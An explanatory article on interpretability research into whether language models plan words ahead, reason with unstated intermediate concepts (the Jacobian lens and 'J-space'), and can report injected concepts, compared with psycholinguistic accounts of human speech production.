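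In 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and he proposed two test questions. In all 128 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 correctly added the atomic number of uranium to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. The harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. With filler, Gemini correctly answered "lead" 80% of the time, while Opus 4.5 was always wrong. By early 2026, then, the best models could often use an unstated intermediate fact, but far from always. Models released since may do better.

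### A rhyme chosen before the line

An intermediate fact can appear and be used within a single forward pass, whereas planning a word means keeping it available while the model writes others. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of this line without regard to the rhyme and chosen a rhyming word only at the end. Anthropic reports that the team expected this and set out to show that the model did not plan.

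The graph instead contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated them, and they contributed to the choice of "rabbit" seven words later. They also affected the words in between. When the model was about to write "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a starving rabbit".

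Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a line that ended in "habit", with different words leading up to it. When the researchers activated a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same change had no effect at any other position they tried. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line about the peaceful night.

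One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare". In that poem, the feature seems to have conveyed the animal rather than the exact word, because a feature that stood only for the sound or spelling of "rabbit" would not have led to "hare". This is a single example.

The experiment is strong evidence that the model can use a planned word to shape a line, but weaker evidence that it usually does. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned a word.

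### Predicting the answer from the prompt

A different kind of study looks for plans that cover whole answers. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes, small networks with one hidden layer, predicted six properties of the coming answer:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
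- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer to a hard question would be right
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes did better than chance on all six, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They also worked on prompts from other datasets, though less well. Within a family, they did better on larger models. They predicted the length of an answer much more accurately than the models did when asked to estimate it.

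For two of the properties, Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at later points in the answer. Accuracy fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a global plan, followed by local word-by-word writing and then a clearer representation of the outcome. But they had trained these probes on prompts, so the dip may only mean that the model encodes the same information differently once it is writing. The later rise may also occur because the text of a story has by then narrowed down the animal.

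Successfully predicting an outcome from a model's activations is weaker evidence for a plan than successfully intervening on them, because the activations may contain the causes of the outcome without containing the outcome itself. For example, a prompt that asks for a proof leads to a longer answer than one that asks for a date, so a probe that detects the type of question can predict the answer's length even if the activations don't yet represent that length. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far in advance, although the task requires no plan.

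They also repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. In Llama 3 8B, their probe predicted which of four animals would appear with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.6 to 0.7, close to the original result. They then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had chosen the animal at that token, the new animal should have appeared in the story. It appeared in less than 10% of cases for every model tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

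The choice could still depend on other positions in the prompt, which the patch didn't change and the model can access directly when it generates later tokens. But the stories also gave little sign of a plan. One includes "a small, curious fox", and almost any animal could follow those adjectives. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the representations influence the answer.

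### How planning varies with model and task

Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter definition of planning. A representation of a later word or concept must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and also to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Suppose a model represents Austin while processing "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". This representation might cause the model to write "Austin", but probably not "is", which would fit any capital. It would then meet only the first condition.

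The choice between "a" and "an" is a small test of whether models represent unstated facts and planned words. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always chose "a", and only the 14-billion model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold made it more likely in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and needs less support from these features.

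This might happen because the vector for "accountant" points partly towards the token "an". To check, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the noun's features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so those features must act largely through other features that promote the article. They got similar results for "is" and "are" in sentences such as "now there is 1 dog", which makes it harder to argue that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word.

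The same models planned much less in couplets. Towards the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end made attention heads attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyme. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models use a new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the new words leading up to the rhyme did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning but little backward planning. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word such as "night" became active slightly before the word and seemed to help set up a phrase such as "in the night".

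Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*. They steered 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from one rhyme to another. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight". To test whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme, the team deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model restored the rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the old one.

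The results disagree partly because the tests differed. Maar and colleagues measured whether the line alone leads to the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the rhyme as they compared the two sets of earlier words, which could hide a small difference. The effects may also be short-range. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme information usually made a difference only near the end of the line.

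Most of the models in Maar and colleagues' study responded strongly only to steering at the last word of the first line. That word's sound has to be available there whether or not the model plans, so changing it is similar to changing the prompt. An effect at the line break would be better evidence that the model has prepared something for the next line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions using probes and patching. In the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, a linear probe at the line break predicted the rhyme word well, even though that word was about eight tokens away. In ordinary text, a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They then replaced the activations at one position, across all layers, with those from a first line that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second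 line took the new rhyme.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. In the other models, attention may have copied the rhyme there without any later step depending on it. In Gemma-3-27B, the effect moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but steering with much more data gave the same pattern for the three largest models.

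Size alone does not explain the difference. Maar and colleagues found strong effects at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, while Ma and Rui found none in a Llama model almost eight times as large. A model also does not necessarily plan whenever it could. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B solved the "grab it" rhyme by improvising. On programming problems, the same model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

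### What "planning" may mean

The rhyme experiments show something more limited than everyday planning, which often involves comparing options, rejecting some and checking progress towards a goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate words active at the line break, and the one it went on to use influenced the words leading up to it. There is no evidence that it composed a trial line for each candidate and compared them, or that it had a plan for the rest of the poem.

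Ordinary training can produce this limited kind of planning. People usually know which noun they are about to use when they write "an", so a network trained on their text predicts the article better if it has already predicted the noun. Predicting the noun therefore helps with the next token, which fits the earlier "breadcrumbs" explanation for information about later text. But training gives the network the correct article after each prediction, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that models trained on their own outputs may plan more.

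Plans can be more or less abstract. A rhyme depends on sound, so a model that plans one has to represent something about the word's form. The Texas features represent a fact that the model never puts into words, which makes them better evidence for a stage more abstract than language. Planning an idea may not be enough to choose the next word. When Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 models answer in Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the noun's gender, the few planning features they found responded to the noun in English. Changing them had little effect on the article. The main reason was probably that there were so few of them, but they may also have lacked the information needed to choose the article, because neither an English noun nor the idea it expresses has a grammatical gender.

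## Which internal concepts a model can report and reason with

Researchers had to find the features for both states before they could swap Texas for California, and the rhyme probes could read only a property that researchers had chosen in advance. Neither method lists the concepts a model is using at a given moment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents a method that comes closer. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for concepts the model could put into words if asked. They found that these concepts also matter for reasoning the model does not write down.

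### Reading a state by its effect on later words

Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, labels an internal state with the words that it makes more likely. A very slight change to the residual stream at one layer and position also changes the final layer's vectors, both at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) describes it. The J-lens uses the average of this matrix:

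J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average runs over many texts, over the positions t in each text, and over every position t′ from t onwards. Each layer has its own J. To read a vector h from that layer, the researchers multiply it by J and treat the result as if it were the final vector:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling that comes before it, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of h.

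Averaging matters because the effect of a state depends on the prompt. Suppose one direction represents France. Moving the state slightly in that direction mainly raises the score of "Paris" in a question about capitals and of "French" in a question about languages. The table gives made-up increases in score.

| Context | "France" | "Paris" | "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the capital | 1 | 3 | 0 |
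| Question about the language | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Travel article | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A lens computed from the first context alone would label the direction "Paris". Averaging across contexts ranks "France" first, because the direction's other effects depend on the question in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, although ten were enough to outperform older lenses.

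The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J changes nothing. It assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions as the last one, which is roughly true only in late layers. The two lenses gave different results on a question whose answer, "red", depends on the unstated planet Mars. Going up through the layers, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (the paper numbers layers as percentages of the network's depth) it gave only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output, gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and so largely hid the step through Mars.

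The J-lens also counts effects on later tokens. In a commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, attributes most of its measured advantage over the logit lens to this. "Basketball" rarely comes straight after "Michael Jordan" but often comes soon after, so a lens that counts effects on later tokens is more likely to detect it at "Jordan".

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) works out that the lens's averaging favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, last over many tokens and stay similar across contexts. Measurements on several open models confirmed this. The lens is therefore well suited to finding a topic that a model uses throughout a sentence, and less suited to finding a concept that it uses only once.

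### The J-space and the coordinate swap

Every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, the direction that most promotes it at a given layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors can express any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as only the sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the network computes lies outside the J-space.

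A coordinate swap exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If V is a matrix whose columns are the J-lens vectors for the two concepts, then

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying h by V⁺ gives c, the amounts of the two vectors in h, accounting for their overlap, and σ swaps those amounts. If h contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", the swap subtracts 3 units of "spider" and adds 3 units of "ant". Activation patching would instead replace all of h.

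### Naming a concept

In the simplest experiment, the team asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

This is unsurprising, since the lens is designed to find directions that promote words. To test whether other representations of the same concept work equally well, the researchers made concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activations for prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component, which carried only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder.

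When the researchers scaled both parts to the same size, swaps along the J-space component succeeded 59% of the time and swaps along the remainder succeeded 5% of the time. They then repeated the remainder swaps while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their normal values in every layer, and the success rate fell to zero. The remainder swaps had worked only when they caused later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

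The model can also keep something in the J-space while it writes about something else. In one test, it had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2, and none of the arithmetic appeared in its text. Partway through "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" in lower layers to "nine" and then "seven" in higher ones. It switched to the rest of the word being copied only in the last few layers.

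### Reasoning with a concept that stays unsaid

The results on reasoning are more informative than those on naming because, in the reasoning experiments, the changed concept differs from the word the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues swapped unstated concepts in several kinds of prompt.

| Task | Concept replaced | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
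| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | big → long, in English | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |
| Second line after "The soldier marched into the night" | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | doubled → tripled | 49 | 70 |

The Chinese example suggests that the J-lens vector for "big" represents something more abstract than a tendency to write that English token, since replacing it produced the Chinese word for "long". In the couplet, the swap changed "coming" to "morning" before the rhyme, so the planned word affected the wording that led up to it, as in the 2025 rhyme experiment.

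On 50 two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one of the same type made the corresponding new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept, such as "spider", before it has computed the answer, such as the number of legs. If the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer, "8", and the swap worked by changing that answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

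In the arithmetic example, the intermediate results appear in order. In Opus 4.5, "21" reached the top of the readout at about layer 71, "42" about eight layers later, and "49" only near the end. The researchers also patched in average activations for other numbers, without using the J-lens, and this changed the answer at the same depths. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, while replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, because the remaining steps were different. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

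To test whether the J-space is special for reasoning, the team again built representations without the lens. For an intermediate concept such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different questions about it. The J-space component held roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping this component changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, or 6% when the J-space amounts were held fixed. This is stronger evidence than the naming result because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee that a direction promoting the word "China" will also lead the model to China's capital.

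A shared representation should also work for more than one question. The researchers applied the same swap from France to China to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered for China each time. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for number words.

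Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was already weak in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers by other means or represent them in directions the lens does not detect. The country results clearly show recombination, because several different lookups use the same state, but there is no such evidence for number words.

### Using information without being able to state it

A model can use information that it cannot report. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. After a Spanish passage, they replaced the model's internal concept of "Spanish" with "French" across the tokens of the question. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent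 Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, interprets this as two routes for using the same fact. The swap affected only the question, so one objection is that the model could still take the language from the passage. But it could also have done that when it had to name the language, and there it followed the swapped value.

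Line length gives a sharper contrast, because the information may not enter the J-space at all. To continue a text with line breaks at a regular width, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. Numbers appeared in the readout when the model was asked how long the line was, but not when it only had to continue the text. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the stated length from 46 to 65 but did not move the line break. When asked for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it.

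These experiments change one concept at a time, but the team also ran a broader test. They removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers, except those for tokens among the model's ten most likely next words. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Scores barely changed on judging grammar, classifying sentiment, finding an answer in a passage, and the multiple-choice test MMLU. On translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and trivia questions, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the normal level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Scores on school maths fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

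### Early, middle and late layers

The J-space works differently at different depths of the network. Up to about layer 38 (again on a scale of 0 to 100), J-lens readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain concepts that often persist from one token to the next, and the swaps described above work in this band. In the last few layers, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token. The paper's names for the three bands (sensory, workspace and motor) come from a comparison with the brain.

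The early noise could be a fault of the lens, since the first layers are furthest from the output. But an experiment that didn't use the lens also suggests a change near layer 38. The researchers filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the mixture. From around layer 38, it was close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This fits a network that settles on one concept before using it, although it doesn't rule out reportable content in earlier layers.

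Within the middle band, the same J-lens label can stand for different things at different layers. In one experiment, the model read 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different one. When the "France" vector was removed at layers 38–54, the model could still name France, but its probability of saying "France" when it was supposed to avoid it rose about fivefold. Removing the vector at layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. The earlier state seems to represent what the description is about, which the model needs in order to avoid naming it, while the later one is closer to a decision to say the word.

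The J-space also holds few concepts at once. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present at any one position, and only one or two at any one layer. A typical readout has about 25 active vectors, but many of them correspond to related words that together describe one idea.

### Whether recalling a fact uses the J-space

The paper classifies one-step factual recall as automatic, and Anthropic's summary of the work lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. The MMLU scores support this, but performance on TriviaQA, which also tests factual knowledge, fell sharply. The swap from France to China also changed the answer to "the capital of France is", which needs only one lookup.

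Question format could explain the difference between the two tests. MMLU lists possible answers, so the model only has to recognise the right one, whereas TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer. Trivia questions also often describe their subject instead of naming it. A question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* is a two-hop question, because the model must first identify the composer as Tchaikovsky.

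The swap from France to China shows that the lookup for capitals can use a country in the J-space, whereas ablating France would test whether it has to. If the J-space contains no country, the model may still use facts that earlier layers added to the vector at "France", though a strong signal for China could override them. If so, the model can recall facts without the J-space, but doesn't always do so.

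Recalled facts may normally pass through the J-space, which would fit the paper's classification less well. The ablation spared words that the model was about to write, but not answers that it was preparing further ahead. Nanda gives a reason to expect recalled facts in the J-space. Many later computations may need a fact that the layers add at "Jordan", so it would be efficient to store the fact in one standard direction that all of them can use. The J-lens finds directions of this kind.

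These explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test by asking about the same named subjects with and without answer options, and removing the subject's J-lens vector and the answer's separately. If the model could still recall the facts without options after either removal, that recall would be automatic in the paper's sense. Until someone runs this test, the results support a narrower claim than Anthropic's summary does, which is that a model can recognise many facts with its J-space suppressed but may need it to produce them.

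### Replications and alternative explanations

Nanda considers the evidence for some kind of working memory in the model overwhelming, but is less sure of the finer claims about its structure. One alternative explanation of the two-hop results is that the model assembles the answer from two parts in parallel, without first identifying a country. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the sum of a general "Frenchness" direction and a direction for capital cities. "Champagne" could then supply the first part and "capital" the second. Swapping France for Japan would work because it also replaces the Frenchness in "Paris".

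The timing result counts against this explanation. If the explanation were correct, swapping France and swapping Paris should be about equally effective in the same layers, but in the Claude models they were not. Nanda and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens averaged over 25 texts.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
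|---|---|
| Changing the item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Two-hop questions | Swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda suspects that the two-hop questions were too easy. They included pairs such as France and Paris, for which the parallel explanation may be correct. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic could come from a weaker model or from mistakes in the experiment. Qwen's layers also divided less clearly into bands than Claude's. Some independent evidence suggests that the J-space exists, but the evidence for ordered steps of reasoning still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

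*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of networks that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, reran the original interventions on three more models. Two-hop swaps succeeded 52%, 29% and 6% of the time. Swaps of the item to be named succeeded 69%, 80% and 98% of the time in the same models, so the model whose reports were easiest to change was the one whose reasoning was hardest to change. If this holds up, the abilities to report a concept and to reason with it need not occur together. But the study also found that an edit made in one lens's coordinates did not persist when the network looped, so some of the failures may be due to the method.

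In November 2026, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* extended the approach to models that accept images. It used 40 questions that showed a national flag and asked about the country's capital, such as which administrative division it is in. Changing the model's internal representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and changing that of the capital as well gave better control.

### What the lens leaves out

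The J-lens can find a concept only if the vocabulary has a token for it. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a "template lens", which averages a model's activations at the end of passages that lead up to a given word. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But this lens sometimes skips intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does. (SCORE, from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), derives its directions from a text for each concept.)

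The concepts a lens can find also depend on the language of the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's group saw such phrases in the readout after ambiguous sentences, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". When the researchers steered Qwen away from these tokens, it was more likely to miss the joke and praise the egg's nutritional value. The result is preliminary, since it comes from six prompts and simply removing the tokens had little effect, but it suggests that models have reportable states that a lens with an English vocabulary would miss.

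Conversely, several vectors may stand for one concept. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, whose commentary appeared alongside Nanda's, point out that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" can each have their own token, while the model may have one representation of a dog and another of a sheepdog. On their view, the J-space approximates the set of concepts the model actually uses. They also doubt that the evidence yet shows a unified system. The lens selects directions with large effects, so it might collect useful but unrelated states and make them look like parts of one mechanism.

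Like the logit lens, a readout can label an internal state only with tokens, so the label "spider" does not show that the model represents the animal by its English name.

Readouts also contain noise. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts make no sense, and they cannot tell whether the lens failed or they did not recognise the content. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that the average mixes two signals, one about the next few tokens and one from concepts at a small number of positions that influence much of the text. Filtering might separate these signals. Readouts also do not show how the model binds concepts together.

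### Descriptions in sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in sentences. One model turns the activation into text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original closely. Sentences can state relations that a list of tokens cannot. The method is also meant to describe the whole activation, including the part outside the J-space.

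The weakness of this training is that it doesn't require the text to be true. Because the two models learn together, the first could write something false that the second has learned to decode correctly, just as two people could agree that "the weather is fine" means "bring money".

Such descriptions can be hard to check, as a comparison in the paper by Gurnee and colleagues shows. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. According to the autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message. The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka". The autoencoder may have found something that the J-lens can't express, or it may have added a detail that fitted the story.

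The same paper presents a compromise, the "oracle lens". It also produces phrases, but the part that turns them back into vectors is trained beforehand and then fixed, so training can't create a private code between the two parts. In Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in rescaled activations, much less than autoencoders recover.

### Asking the model about an injected concept

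Lindsey tested introspection by adding the vector for a concept to a model's activations, telling the model that someone may have implanted a thought, and asking what it noticed. Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test to the J-lens. When they injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model read the user's message, it later reported detecting lightning. It did not say the word earlier in its answer, which suggests that the vector did more than push it to say "lightning" at every opportunity. The model correctly reported most of the injected concepts.

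As with naming, the J-space component of a concept vector worked nearly as well as the J-lens vector itself, and the rest of the concept vector rarely produced a report. When the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copied J-space content between positions, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower it. A report therefore seems to depend on the concept reaching the J-space and on attention then carrying it to the answer.

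These tests can mislead in both directions. When the researchers injected nothing but began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The model may not have made this up entirely, because "elephant" was already high in the J-lens while it read the question. But the researchers had not injected the concept, so the model was wrong about where it came from.

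A model's denial that a concept is present is no more reliable. *Pranav Viswanath's Shortform* describes splitting concept vectors for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into a J-space part and a remainder, then injecting each separately. The model reported the J-space part but not the remainder, even though the remainder still steered its behaviour and a natural language autoencoder could detect it.

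A correct report of a state's content does not show that the model can observe how it reached that state. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work by the same Anthropic group, in which researchers asked a model how it had added two numbers. The model's explanation had little to do with the computation that produced the answer.

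## How people get from knowledge to words, and how models compare

People also have little insight into how they produce an answer. Speakers usually know what they want to express but are unaware of the steps that turn it into speech, according to the article on language production in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Psychologists have had to infer these steps from slips of the tongue, delays and eye movements. Levelt's *Speaking* (1989) divided the process into message generation, grammatical encoding, phonological encoding and articulation, and much later research uses this framework.

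### From a message to a spoken sentence

The encyclopedia uses the example of a person who describes a picture by saying "Bees are stinging a man."

| Stage | What it adds to this sentence |
|---|---|
| Message generation | The event STING, with BEES acting and MAN acted on |
| Grammatical encoding | The words "bees", "sting" and "man", their order, and "are" to match the plural |
| Phonological encoding | The sounds of each word, arranged in syllables |
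| Articulation | The movements that produce the sounds |

The message assigns roles but has no word order. People tend to mention humans early, so an English speaker could express it as "A man is being stung by bees". A Japanese speaker would put the verb last. The English speaker also has to choose between "man", "guy" and "victim".

In Levelt's account, the preverbal message is already adapted to language, because it consists of concepts that the language has words for. *The ability to speak* (Levelt, 1995) reports an experiment in which people described a path through coloured dots on a table. Two thirds followed the path with their eyes and called the last turn "left". The rest described the path as if walking along it and called the same turn "right". They all saw the same layout, but to talk about it they had to represent the turn as either the concept LEFT or the concept RIGHT.

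So before people have words, they can have both knowledge, such as the layout of the dots, and a message, which selects part of that knowledge and puts it into concepts that language can express. The J-lens can find only concepts that have a token, so its findings in a language model are more like the parts of a message than the knowledge behind it. The vector at "Jordan", which encodes his sport, league and nationality, is more like the knowledge.

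The next step is to choose words. Levelt proposes that speakers first select a lemma, an entry in their mental dictionary that contains a word's grammar but not its sounds, and then retrieve the sounds. Speech errors support this division. Someone who means "chair" may select a word with a similar meaning, such as "couch", and pronounce it correctly. If they instead say "bear", which sounds similar, they have probably selected the right word but retrieved the wrong sounds. Errors would be unlikely to divide so cleanly between meaning and sound if people retrieved both together.

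In a tip-of-the-tongue state, the first step succeeds and the second fails. An Italian speaker who cannot find the word for "pen" usually still knows that it is feminine. Hearing some of the word's sounds helps the speaker recall it a great deal, but further hints about its meaning help little or not at all.

Reaction times give similar evidence. People take about 200 milliseconds longer to name a picture of a moth than one of a mouse, because "moth" is the rarer word. Levelt and Jescheniak tested which step causes the delay by using words that sound alike, such as the rare "wee" and the common "we". People produced the rare words in these pairs as quickly as common ones, so the delay must come from retrieving the sounds, which "wee" shares with "we".

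A model of word selection by Ardi Roelofs, which Levelt describes, has a close mathematical relative in language models. If aᵢ is the activation of lemma i, the probability of selecting it at a given moment is

P(i) = aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

A picture of a sheep mainly activates "sheep", but some activation spreads to "goat" through shared concepts such as ANIMAL and MILK. Each word's probability is its share of the total activation, so made-up activations of 8 and 2 would give 80% and 20%. The softmax at the end of a language model has the same form, but uses e raised to the power of each token's score in place of the activation.

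However, a token already has a spelling, so a model chooses a word and its form together when it picks a token. Near-synonyms also affect people and models differently. If about half of speakers call a picture "couch" and the rest call it "sofa", people take longer to name it than a picture that nearly everyone calls "baby". The language model that gave "safety" and "protection" equal probabilities needed no extra time, because every token takes one forward pass.

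People rarely, if ever, plan a whole utterance before they start to speak. Their eye movements show that they plan later words while saying earlier ones. Someone who describes a scene by saying "A man is stung by bees" looks at the man for about a second before speaking, then looks at the bees while saying "A man is stung by". Language models similarly mix planning and improvisation. Some choose a rhyme several words ahead and leave much of the line undecided.

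A speaker has to keep a message in mind from one word to the next, while a language model can use attention to read its states at every earlier position. The model could therefore gather what it needs for each token without forming one message for the whole sentence. Most experiments on models concern a single concept, such as France or a rhyme word, so they don't show whether models form a message for a whole sentence.

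Researchers disagree about the human stages. In *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999) argue that the stages run in sequence, each feeding the next. In other theories the stages overlap and influence one another. *Language Production and Prediction in a Parallel Activation Model* presents evidence for a more radical view, that a word's meaning, grammar and sound become active in parallel. If that is right, processing across a language model's layers may be more sequential than human word retrieval.

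### Thinking without language

The message behind "Bees are stinging a man" specifies who does what to whom. Grammar expresses the same roles, so understanding them might require language. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, tested whether it does with drawings of likely events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, and unlikely ones, such as a criminal arresting a police officer. Both drawings contain the same two people, so telling the drawings apart requires knowing who is arresting whom.

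The researchers gave this task to two men with global aphasia, a severe loss of language caused by brain damage. The men judged whether the events were plausible nearly as well as healthy people their age, but they did very badly at matching sentences to the drawings. They could represent the roles in an event without being able to use the sentence that describes it.

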